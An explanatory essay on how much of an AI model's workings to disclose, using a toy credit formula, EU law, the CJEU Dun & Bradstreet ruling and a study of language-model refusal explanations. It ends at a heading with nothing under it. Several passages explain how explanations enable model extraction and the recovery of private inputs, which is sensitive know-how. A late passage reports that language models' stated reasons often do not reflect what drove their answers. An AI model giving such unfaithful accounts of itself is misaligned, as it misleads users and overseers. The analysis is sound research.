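# How much of an AI model's workings to disclose to users, and what disclosure costs in privacy and security

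## What can be disclosed about a model, to whom, and for what purpose

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a typed question, into an output, such as a score or a paragraph of text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit example data. A small model may have few enough weights for a person to check by hand, but the large language models behind chatbots have billions, and even their developers cannot tell from the weights why a model gave a particular answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for finding such reasons. Transparency is a broader term that covers almost anything an organisation tells other people about its model.

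*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven definitions of transparency. One requires plain-language notice of what happens to consumers' data, while another requires enough detail for someone else to reproduce a system's performance. Policymakers and engineers who both ask for transparency therefore often misunderstand each other.

An effect explanation is an account of what in a person's case led to the result and what would have changed it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant how much a missed payment hurt her. Mechanism disclosure reveals part of how the model computes, as when a bank publishes its scoring formula.

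### A toy credit model

A very small example makes the difference concrete. A lender scores each applicant with this formula:

Score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at the address

The lender approves applicants who score 6 or more. One applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, so the lender refuses her. All three inputs are continuous, so half a missed payment is a valid input. Banks use more inputs and more complicated formulas, and some of the leaks described below happen much more easily in this model than in a real one.

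The loan officer who runs the model is its user. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the model helps make a decision about, whether or not she uses it.

### From a bare notice to the weights

The least an organisation can disclose is that it used a model. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required this of chatbots and similar systems since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The rule does not cover systems that run in the background. The toy lender's model never talks to the applicant, so this rule would not require the lender to tell her about it. A related rule requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them,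 but not to explain what the system is for.

The next things a developer can disclose are a model's purpose and data. The toy lender could say that it estimates credit risk from income, missed payments and years at the address, without disclosing the numbers. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for it. Such a summary describes the model in general but doesn't show a person which facts about her the model used.

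An effect explanation would tell the refused applicant that she fell two points short, that the missed payment took off three, and that another 1,000 euros a month would have got her the loan. The last item is a counterfactual, a changed version of her data that would have produced a different result. It also offers her recourse if she can make the change. European law points towards this kind of disclosure. *Article 86*, the European Commission's consolidated text of that part of the AI Act, covers decisions made with the help of certain high-risk systems. A person affected by such a decision may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision from the organisation using the system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental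 rights.

The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses. The rules that classify those uses start to apply only on 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so the right to an explanation will probably apply to few decisions before then. How much detail the right will require is debatable. The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets it broadly. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for the system's purpose, the specific data used, and an account of how those data led to the outcome.

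Feature attributions give a number for how much each input pushed the result up or down. The refused applicant's attributions are +4 for income, −3 for the missed payment and +3 for her years at the address, measured against an imaginary applicant with zero in every field. Shapley values, a widely used kind of attribution, average an input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. In a formula as simple as this one, the order makes no difference.

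A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as each input changes slightly. In a linear model with weights 2, −3 and 1, the gradient is those same three numbers, so a lender that printed it on a single refusal letter would reveal its formula. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so one gradient describes the model's behavior only near that input.

Many language models write out step-by-step text before they answer, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and companies disagree about who may read it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace of their reasoning models, both on screen and through their programming interfaces. Anthropic does not return the raw trace under any setting. Developers can instead receive a summary written by a second model or an empty field, which is the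 default on Anthropic's newest models, according to its developer guide *Thinking*. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and gives a summary to developers who ask for one. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host its downloadable model can pass the raw trace on.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The closest equivalents in the toy model are the three products it adds up (4, −3 and 3). A large network produces thousands of unlabelled activations at every layer, so a researcher needs a tool such as a probe to read them. A probe is a small classifier trained to pick out one property, such as the user's presumed age.

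The fullest disclosure includes the weights and the training data. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can compute every attribution, gradient and activation for any input. Disclosing the training data exposes other people's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore puts training data in a separate category of access, together with source code, logs and internal company documents.

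This order is only rough. In the toy example, disclosing the gradient amounts to disclosing the weights, which come several steps later in the order. A reasoning trace that repeats a user's medical history may expose more about her than a table of activations would. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, concluded that no family of explanation is uniformly unsafe. The danger depends on which signal is exposed, how an attacker obtains it, what the attacker wants and what the attacker already knows.

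*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one input and its output, from global explanations, which describe the model's overall behaviour. An applicant usually needs a local explanation, while someone looking for discrimination needs either a global explanation or a large number of local ones.

### Who asks, and why

Lists of recipients vary. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) starts from the five groups in IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Developers appear on other lists, but they already have the model. The recipients who matter for a decision about disclosure are these:

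| Recipient | Main interest | A question for the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| User (the loan officer) | Knowing when to rely on the score | What does the score leave out that I can see in the file? |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Correcting errors, contesting the refusal, finding recourse, knowing her profile | Which facts about me counted, and how much? |
| Researcher | Finding bias or danger that nobody has looked for | Does the address term shut out recent migrants? |
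| Auditor | Checking the lender's claims | Is the formula in use the one in the documentation? |
| Regulator | Enforcing the law | Do refused applicants get the explanation they are owed? |
| Public | Judging whether such systems are acceptable | What do lenders use these models for? |

*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes users from affected persons, calling them decision makers and decision subjects. A doctor who uses a medical recommendation system needs information that helps her catch its mistakes before they reach the patient. The patient needs enough information to challenge the result. That may include her legal rights, which no attribution method explains. One person can be both user and affected person, as when a company estimates a chatbot user's age from the conversation and restricts the answers accordingly.

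The applicant needs different information for different purposes. Suppose the missed payment was the bank's clerical error. To correct it, she needs to see the input, "missed payments: 1", but hardly needs the formula; with the entry at zero, she scores 7 and gets the loan. If the entry is right, she may want recourse, and for that she needs to know how far her score fell short. She may also think it unfair to count years at an address at all. To object to that rule, she needs to know it exists, even if her own three years helped her.

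People may also have a separate interest in knowing how a system has profiled them, even when they have no decision to overturn. Individual explanations are least useful for detecting bias, because even a good explanation of one refusal cannot show whether the lender turns down one group more often than another.

More detail can make a disclosure less useful to some recipients. Mei and colleagues warn that too little disclosure leaves people unsatisfied, while too much can overload them and lower their trust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formal documentation regulators and auditors want may conflict with the simplicity end users want. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, concludes that even a fully transparent model does not automatically meet a recipient's need. In the toy example, an applicant who cannot do algebra gets little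 from a formula with three terms, although nothing in it is hidden.

Specialists can use far more, and mostly do not get it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access of outside evaluators, who test advanced models for dangerous abilities, into three levels:

- Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace.
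- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens everything, including gradients and the ability to retrain the model.

Deeper access to a model helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that they would miss by only questioning it. It also gives them more information to leak or misuse. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably contain these risks with safeguards that other industries already use, such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

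Charnock and colleagues found that, in practice, evaluators often get only black-box access and days of testing where they might want weeks. Two organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, reports that evaluators rarely if ever see training data, internals or reasoning traces, though Charnock and colleagues note recent evaluations that did include traces.

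Regulators can demand access that evaluators have to request. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

### Three ways a disclosure can leak

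Any of these recipients, or someone who steals from them, may use a disclosure in ways the organisation did not intend. Researchers concentrate on three such uses.

**Model extraction** means building a working copy of a model from what its interface returns. It mainly harms the company that owns the model, but an attacker can also use the copy to practise attacks on people's data.

**Membership inference** is working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. This alone can harm the person. If the toy lender had fitted its weights only on customers who defaulted, anyone who could show that a customer's record was in the data would know that the customer had defaulted.

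**Inversion** is reconstructing private input or training data from what a model or explanation reveals. Anyone who knows the toy model's weights and finds the attributions +4, −3 and +3 in a discarded letter can divide each attribution by its weight to recover the applicant's income, her missed payment and her three years at the address. This works even if her data was never used to train the model.

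The discarded letter shows why it matters to distinguish the people involved in an attack. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to name three roles in every attack: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whom it concerns, and the adversary. Here the caller is the loan officer, the data subject is the applicant, and the adversary is whoever goes through the bin. Limiting how many requests each caller may send would not protect the applicant, because this adversary doesn't need to send any.

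### Measuring what an explanation adds

A successful attack on a system that gives explanations does not prove that the explanations were to blame. Ordinary outputs leak as well. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the extra leakage of an explanation as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, with everything else held fixed:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

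M measures the success of the attacker A, o is the ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries the attacker may send. The choice of M depends on the leak. For extraction, it might be how often the copy agrees with the original after a fixed number of queries. For membership inference, it might be the share of training records the attacker identifies with very few false alarms. Where M measures error, as it often does for inversion, the sign flips.

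The toy example shows how much the fixed terms matter. Suppose the lender returns the numerical score to anyone who submits an application, and an attacker knows that the formula is linear but doesn't know its three weights or whether it adds a constant. The attacker can solve for these four unknowns with four well-chosen applications, or with one if the lender also returns the gradient. Let M be 1 for an exact copy of the formula and 0 for anything less. With one to three queries allowed, the extra leakage from the gradient is 1 − 0 = 1. With four allowed, it is 1 − 1 = 0, because the scores alone already reveal the formula. Adding gradients would be a much greater risk for a lender that returned only "approved" or "refused", since an attacker would otherwise have to search for the point at which refusals turn into approvals.

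Many published attacks do not allow this subtraction because they change several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of a membership attack on image classifiers that used explanations to choose which parts of a picture to disturb, then measured how the model's confidence fell. It did far better than older attacks, but so did a version that chose the parts without explanations, so some of the gain came from the new procedure.

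### Four positions

The discussion below covers four competing positions on how much to disclose. The first is to tell people what counted in their case and what would have changed the result, without disclosing the model's internal workings. The second is to show internals, on the ground that people have a claim to see what a model has computed about them and that its outputs may not reveal it. The third is to withhold internals, because weights, activations and raw reasoning traces help competitors copy a model and attackers exploit it. The fourth is to vary the amount of detail according to each recipient's interest and the duties of confidence they accept.

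## The case for explaining effects rather than mechanisms

Much of the argument for this position grew out of a 2017 dispute among legal scholars about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gave people a right to an explanation when a computer made a decision about them. Such a right faced obstacles, since complex models are hard to explain and companies want to keep them secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation can avoid most of these obstacles because it does not have to describe the model at all.

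In one published example, a bank refuses a man a loan and tells him that his annual income was £30,000 and that he would have got the loan with £45,000. He learns which fact led to the refusal and how much it would have had to change, but nothing about how the bank's model works.

### What a counterfactual gives the applicant

The toy lender could give its refused applicant, who scored 4 and needed 6, at least three statements of this kind.

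| If this had been different | Her score would have been | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3,000 euros a month | 6 − 3 + 3 = 6 | Approved |
| No missed payments | 4 − 0 + 3 = 7 | Approved |
| Five years at her address | 4 − 3 + 5 = 6 | Approved |

Each row changes one fact and holds the others constant, as Wachter and colleagues' definition requires. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time.

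The row about missed payments is the most useful for contesting the refusal. The GDPR lets people correct wrong data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues saw no duty, at the time they wrote, for a company to say which records had influenced a decision. Without that information, someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. A counterfactual shows the applicant which entry mattered, so she can dispute it if it is wrong.

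If the entry is correct, she can use the row about income to decide whether to apply again after a pay rise, as long as the lender still uses the same formula. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could agree by contract to give the better result to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period.

Wachter and colleagues' case against describing the mechanism is mostly practical. People can hold around seven items in working memory, while the large neural networks of 2017 already had more than ten million parameters, so they doubted that any account of such a network's internal logic could mean much to a layperson. A counterfactual also contains no other customer's data and reveals little about the algorithm, so a company has less reason to refuse it. However, a person who collects enough counterfactuals can copy a model, which is part of the case for withholding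 internals. Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies should give counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, even where a human made the final decision.

### Choosing which change to report

Most refusals have many possible counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose among them. Wachter and colleagues let an algorithm search for the smallest change that produces the desired result. Given a trained model f, a person's data x and a target score y′, the algorithm looks for altered data x′ that minimise

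λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises altered data whose score misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the person's real data. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

Much depends on how the toy lender measures the distance d. Suppose it adds up the squares of the changes. The smallest change that lifts the applicant from 4 to 6 is then 286 euros more income, 0.43 fewer missed payments and 0.14 more years at her address, all at once. Nobody can act on that, and it also reveals most of the lender's formula, because the three changes are in the same ratio as the formula's weights, 2 to −3 to 1.

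Wachter and colleagues prefer a different distance. They divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far a typical person lies from the median, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Suppose the MAD among the toy lender's customers is 1,000 euros for income, half a missed payment, and four years for time at an address. The distance to a score of 6 is then 1/1 = 1 through income alone, (2/3)/0.5, or about 1.33, through missed payments, and 2/4 = 0.5 through time at her address. Minimizing this distance tends to put the whole change into one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short and readable. Here the explanation would be that she needed two more years at her address.

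That is the smallest change by this measure but perhaps the least helpful, since she can only wait. To address this problem, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with consideration for what a person can change.

A test of the method used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against Black students. For one white student, the explanation was that an exam score of 34.0 would have produced an average prediction. For each of the two Black students in the published sample of five, the explanation included both a different exam score and the condition "and you were 'white'". These explanations show that the network depends on race, without anyone having to interpret its 941 weights.

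A counterfactual can show that a model used a variable, but not that it ignored one. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that mentions only income is therefore no evidence that the model ignored race or anything else.

A counterfactual also describes only the model. In a second demonstration, on diabetes risk, the algorithm calculated the insulin level that would have given one woman a score of 0.51. The model cannot establish whether lowering her insulin would protect her from diabetes. In real life, changing one input may also change another. Suppose the toy applicant follows the lender's hint about income and moves to another city for a job paying 3,000 euros. Her years at the address fall to zero and her new score is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, which is worse than before. Wachter and colleagues accept this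 limit, but note that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once, and that it still shows people what counted in the past decision even when it is a poor guide to the next one.

### Why anyone would owe an explanation

Wachter and colleagues show that counterfactuals are useful and fairly easy to produce, but that alone doesn't oblige a company to provide them. The philosopher Vredenburgh makes a moral argument for such an obligation in *The Right to Explanation*.

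Vredenburgh starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He never learns the court's rules either, so he cannot obey them or answer the charge, and he is executed a year later. She calls what he lacks informed self-advocacy and divides it into three abilities. Representation is the ability to influence the rules, agency is the ability to plan ahead to meet them, and accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness put right.

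Vredenburgh adopts an account of rights on which a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and not impose too great a burden. She thinks self-advocacy meets these conditions where an institution, such as an employer, lender or welfare office, has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. An opaque model threatens this interest in the same way as an opaque bureaucracy, so her argument doesn't depend on a computer being involved.

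Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing, such as the results of an audit, is not an adequate substitute for explanations. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint and filed one. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a parent and would probably have done nothing with the same evidence, because they would not have known why an employer treats such a score as relevant or whether it is allowed to.

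Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state their rules in general terms and give the reasons for them, rather than offer a counterfactual. For people who want to plan ahead, she adds facts about what tends to cause the outcome the rules are meant to produce, such as what generally helps borrowers repay their loans. In a footnote, she distinguishes this proposal from that of Wachter and colleagues.

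In the toy case, the lender would tell the applicant that it considers income, missed payments and years at an address, and that it includes the last because it believes settled people repay more reliably. She could then object to the address rule, which the counterfactual about income does not mention. Vredenburgh's explanation omits the weights and the code, so it counts as explaining effects, but it reveals more of the lender's policy than one counterfactual does.

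Vredenburgh spends much of the article on the problem of cost. A detailed explanation is beyond most people, a simple one may be too inaccurate to use, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. She settles on high-level rules and free experts who help people apply them, much as caseworkers have long done in welfare offices. One of her examples is an Australian system that flagged people for supposed welfare debts. It averaged each person's income over the whole year, so it wrongly flagged many seasonal workers who had earned nothing in the weeks when they claimed. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

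Some models may be too complex even for this. Vredenburgh would forbid the use of such a model if it distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, and nobody can find out how to satisfy its rules. If it distributes benefits, she would accept a rougher explanation.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, agree that explanations sometimes matter, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation of why an office stopped someone's benefits is of little use if there is no way to appeal. The objection seems strongest where nobody can fix the criteria beforehand. A hiring committee may discover what it values only by comparing candidates, and a simple rule it announces afterwards may misdescribe its choice. The objection seems weaker for a lender that applied an existing formula.

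### A refused phone contract

The law has since moved towards both arguments. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the GDPR does contain a binding right to an explanation, contrary to what Wachter and colleagues had written. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is also the fullest official account so far of what such an explanation should contain.

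The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she could not afford it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The company went to court and argued that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

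The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally toward it. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless found that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city.

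The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same number of points.

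The expert wanted the company to add a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that she could check all this.

There was good reason to check what the company had told CK. The information she received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit, but the operator received an assessment that treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company had told her something untrue, and it asked the CJEU how much information a person in her position may demand.

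The CJEU held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. She needs that explanation to contest the decision, which is a separate right under the GDPR. The Court's reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's, since it treats understanding as something people need to exercise their other rights effectively.

The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used, however complex the process is. It did not adopt the expert's list as the standard for an explanation. In paragraph 59 it held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The toy lender's formula might be simple enough to meet this standard, but few real formulas are.

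In paragraph 62, the CJEU comes close to endorsing Wachter and colleagues. It says the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That judgement is left to the Vienna court, but the CJEU's wording probably requires more than one convenient counterfactual. If the toy lender told its applicant only that an income of 3,000 euros would have been enough, she would not know that it had used her address, yet the CJEU says she must be able to understand which data it used. A list of the three inputs, with a counterfactual for each, would come much closer to meeting that requirement.

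The Court held that the company had to explain the difference between the score it gave CK and the contradictory score from the profiling that led to the refusal.

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data where access would endanger a company's business secrets. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and national law cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

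Under this arrangement CK gets an account of effects, while a court can examine the mechanism. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows how much a company will have to hand over, or what safeguards will protect a secret once an authority has it. CMS expects some companies to stop invoking trade secrets for fear of having to submit them, and advises companies to write explanations good enough that the issue doesn't arise. If companies take that advice, applicants benefit even when no court examines the mechanism. On the day of the judgment, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had refused, on grounds of trade secrecy, to disclose how it calculated a mortgage rate.

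The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, the governments of the EU member states agreed on a negotiating position on amendments to it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council still has to negotiate the text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 22 October 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, sums up the Council's position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection.

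In mid-November the amendments were still proposals. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute think the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights, according to Muna Turki's report on their study, which appears on Netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights at work. CK's case began with the same right of access, so narrowing that right would make it harder for people like her to bring similar cases.

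### True reasons that leave people refused

The Court and the scholars assume that people can use an account of effects. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) tested that assumption on the explanations that language models write. It looked at decisions made by fixed rules, where one can compute exactly whether acting on an explanation would change the result.

His opening example concerns American public housing. A family applies with net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Arunkumar V gave the rules and the application to Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model correctly answered that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be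 refused a second time because of the home.

Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. The family is refused for two such reasons, its assets and its home. An explanation offers recourse exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it misses a reason entirely, changing the cited facts leaves that reason in place, and the refusal stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would help, the remaining facts force the refusal by themselves, so they must contain a reason that the explanation missed.

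Recourse requires that the person's request stay the same. If a college refuses a student one kind of grant, applying for something else does not count as recourse.

The toy model looks harmless by this test. Its applicant has only one reason in the technical sense, made up of all three of her facts, because a large enough change in any of them would get her approved. Citing any one of them is therefore enough. Suppose the lender also adds two rules that automatically refuse anyone who has missed a payment and anyone who has spent less than four years at an address. Both rules exclude her. If the lender tells her only about the missed payment, she might get the record corrected and reach a score of 7, but the lender would still refuse her because of the address.

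Real rule systems look more like this second version. Arunkumar V converted seven of them into programs. Three cover American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, no single true reason was enough for 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals that had two or more independent reasons. The exception was a set of access rules whose reasons all share one fact, the person's role, so citing any reason in full also covers the others.

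Arunkumar V then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Explanations are usually graded on whether the reasons they give are correct, but when a refusal had several reasons, correctness was almost useless for predicting whether an explanation would help. He measured the probability that a check ranks a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one, where 0.5 is chance. Correctness scored 0.93 on the smaller models' explanations when a refusal had a single reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when it had several. Among the explanations that covered one reason completely, 37 per cent would still have left the person refused.

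Stronger models did much better. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave explanations that offered recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23 to 70 per cent. But even the frontier models averaged only about 84 per cent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Arunkumar V retested three of the frontier models with more reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

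These figures are an upper limit on how often the advice works, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it never says which change. In a separate test, Arunkumar V asked 13 models, most of them small, to address the refused person directly, and then applied exactly the changes they proposed. Depending on the model, the advice worked in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, while 37 to 95 per cent of the same explanations passed.

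The test's cases are artificial combinations of facts, drawn without regard to how common each combination is among real applicants, and its programs simplify the regulations. Nobody who had been refused read any of the explanations. These limits don't affect the logical point about independent reasons, which readers can verify from the rules alone.

The study weakens the case for counterfactuals less than it may seem to, if a company computes them as Wachter and colleagues intended. Their algorithm looks for altered data that actually produce the other result, so in the housing case a successful search would have to change both the assets and the home. The study does count against looser practices that people may mistake for counterfactuals, because these can produce a letter that is entirely true but still leads someone to fix the wrong thing. One is to have a language model read the rules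 and write a plausible letter. Another is to name the main reasons for a refusal, which, as Vredenburgh mentions, American credit law requires lenders to do.

When Arunkumar V told three of the smaller models to say exactly what the person would need to change, the share of explanations offering recourse hardly moved. Asking for every rule behind the refusal did help, and all 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent improved by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The three smaller models did best, averaging 95 per cent, when they were given reasons that had already been computed and asked to put them into words. An organisation that runs the decision system can supply those reasons, but an outsider with a chatbot cannot. The outsider's explanations may be much less likely to offer recourse, since the strongest open model fell from 97 to 58 per cent when it had to explain refusals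 without seeing the rules.

A useful account of effects can therefore be much longer than one sentence. The housing office has to reveal two rules, and an office with five independent grounds for refusing someone has to reveal five. For public benefits this discloses little that is new, since the regulations are already public and the family only needs to know which ones apply. A private lender with unpublished grounds for refusal discloses part of its policy with each one it names. Arunkumar V raises the same worry about access control, where a full list of reasons can help an intruder probe the system. For benefits, he thinks the applicant's interest outweighs this risk, and he recommends naming every reason or at least saying that there is more than one.

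Some people cannot change the facts that count against them. In the three benefit systems, facts that Arunkumar V treated as unchangeable, such as citizenship, were enough on their own to cause between 45 and 86 per cent of the refusals that had several reasons. He counted every combination of facts equally, so these are not rates among real applicants. Still, a person in this position needs to be told that nothing she does will help, and a lender or agency that always offers a counterfactual will mislead her.

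### Who can check the explanation

The recipient usually cannot tell whether an account of effects is true. CK received a favourable score and a line about equal weighting, and she could see that something was wrong only because the refusal contradicted them. If the company had sent her a low score with the same line, she would have had no reason to suspect anything.

A true explanation can also hide what matters most. Suppose the toy lender secretly takes two points off anyone from a certain postcode. A man from that postcode earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at his address for three years. His score is 6 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and the lender refuses him. It tells him, correctly, that he would have got the loan if he earned 4,000 euros a month. He could confirm this by earning more and reapplying, but he still would not know that a neighbour with identical finances,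 just outside the postcode, already has the loan. This is the same one-way inference as in the law-school experiment, except that here the lender chooses which counterfactual he sees.

People who favour disclosing internals can fairly say that the formula would have exposed the postcode term at once. The usual reply is that somebody has to see the formula, but it need not be the applicant. A court or an auditor with access to the lender's system can enter the man's data, confirm the score of 4, check that 4,000 euros changes the result, and then change the postcode too. A reviewer cannot read the answer off a large neural network as she could from a formula, but she can still run thousands of altered applications through it and see which changes matter, provided she confirms it is the same model the lender used.

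A reviewer who wants to know whether an explanation offers recourse has to ask about that directly. Arunkumar V also used three language models to judge the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to between 84 and 89 per cent of the explanations, and their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the ones that offered recourse. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97 per cent of the time, and the weakest did so 67 per cent of the time. Only the exact computation from the rules showed which judge to trust, so a reviewer who can run the decision system is in a much better position than one who can only read the explanations.

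The reply works only if someone reviews the explanation. The CJEU described a duty to hand over protected material when a company claims that an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data. A company that sends a plausible but misleading letter makes no such claim, and the man from the wrong postcode sees no reason to complain. Vredenburgh's free experts would help, because an adviser who sees many refusals from one district can notice a pattern that no single applicant could.

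Review is also slow. The Austrian authorities had the power to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation from the start, but the enforcement office was satisfied without receiving anything new. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019. The CJEU ruled more than five years later and sent the dispute, which was over a 10-euro phone contract, back to Vienna.

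## The case for showing users a model's internals

CK could see that her score contradicted the refusal. The case for showing a model's internals starts from the fact that people talking to a chatbot rarely have anything to compare. If the model treats a user as a teenager, or as short of money, the user sees a fluent answer but no sign of the guess behind it.

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reason it gives may be false. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) cites several studies in which language models' stated reasons did not describe what had determined their decisions. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can sound right without having any connection to the computation that produced the original answer.

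A list of the facts that affected a decision serves a loan applicant well, but it is harder to produce for a chatbot user. A loan file has an entry for each fact, but nobody typed in the chatbot user's age or income, so there is no entry to report or correct.

A model's guess about a user can influence its answers without appearing in the text. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) gives an example from Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when the user asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event. It switched to feminine forms when she mentioned that she might wear a dress. In English, the same guess could shape the advice without changing any pronouns.

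People also have a particular interest in how a system represents them. Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if she was getting fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and that the system's guess about a user matters more when the advice is medical or legal. She might want to know even if the advice was good, because the system has still classified her.

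### A dashboard with two subjects

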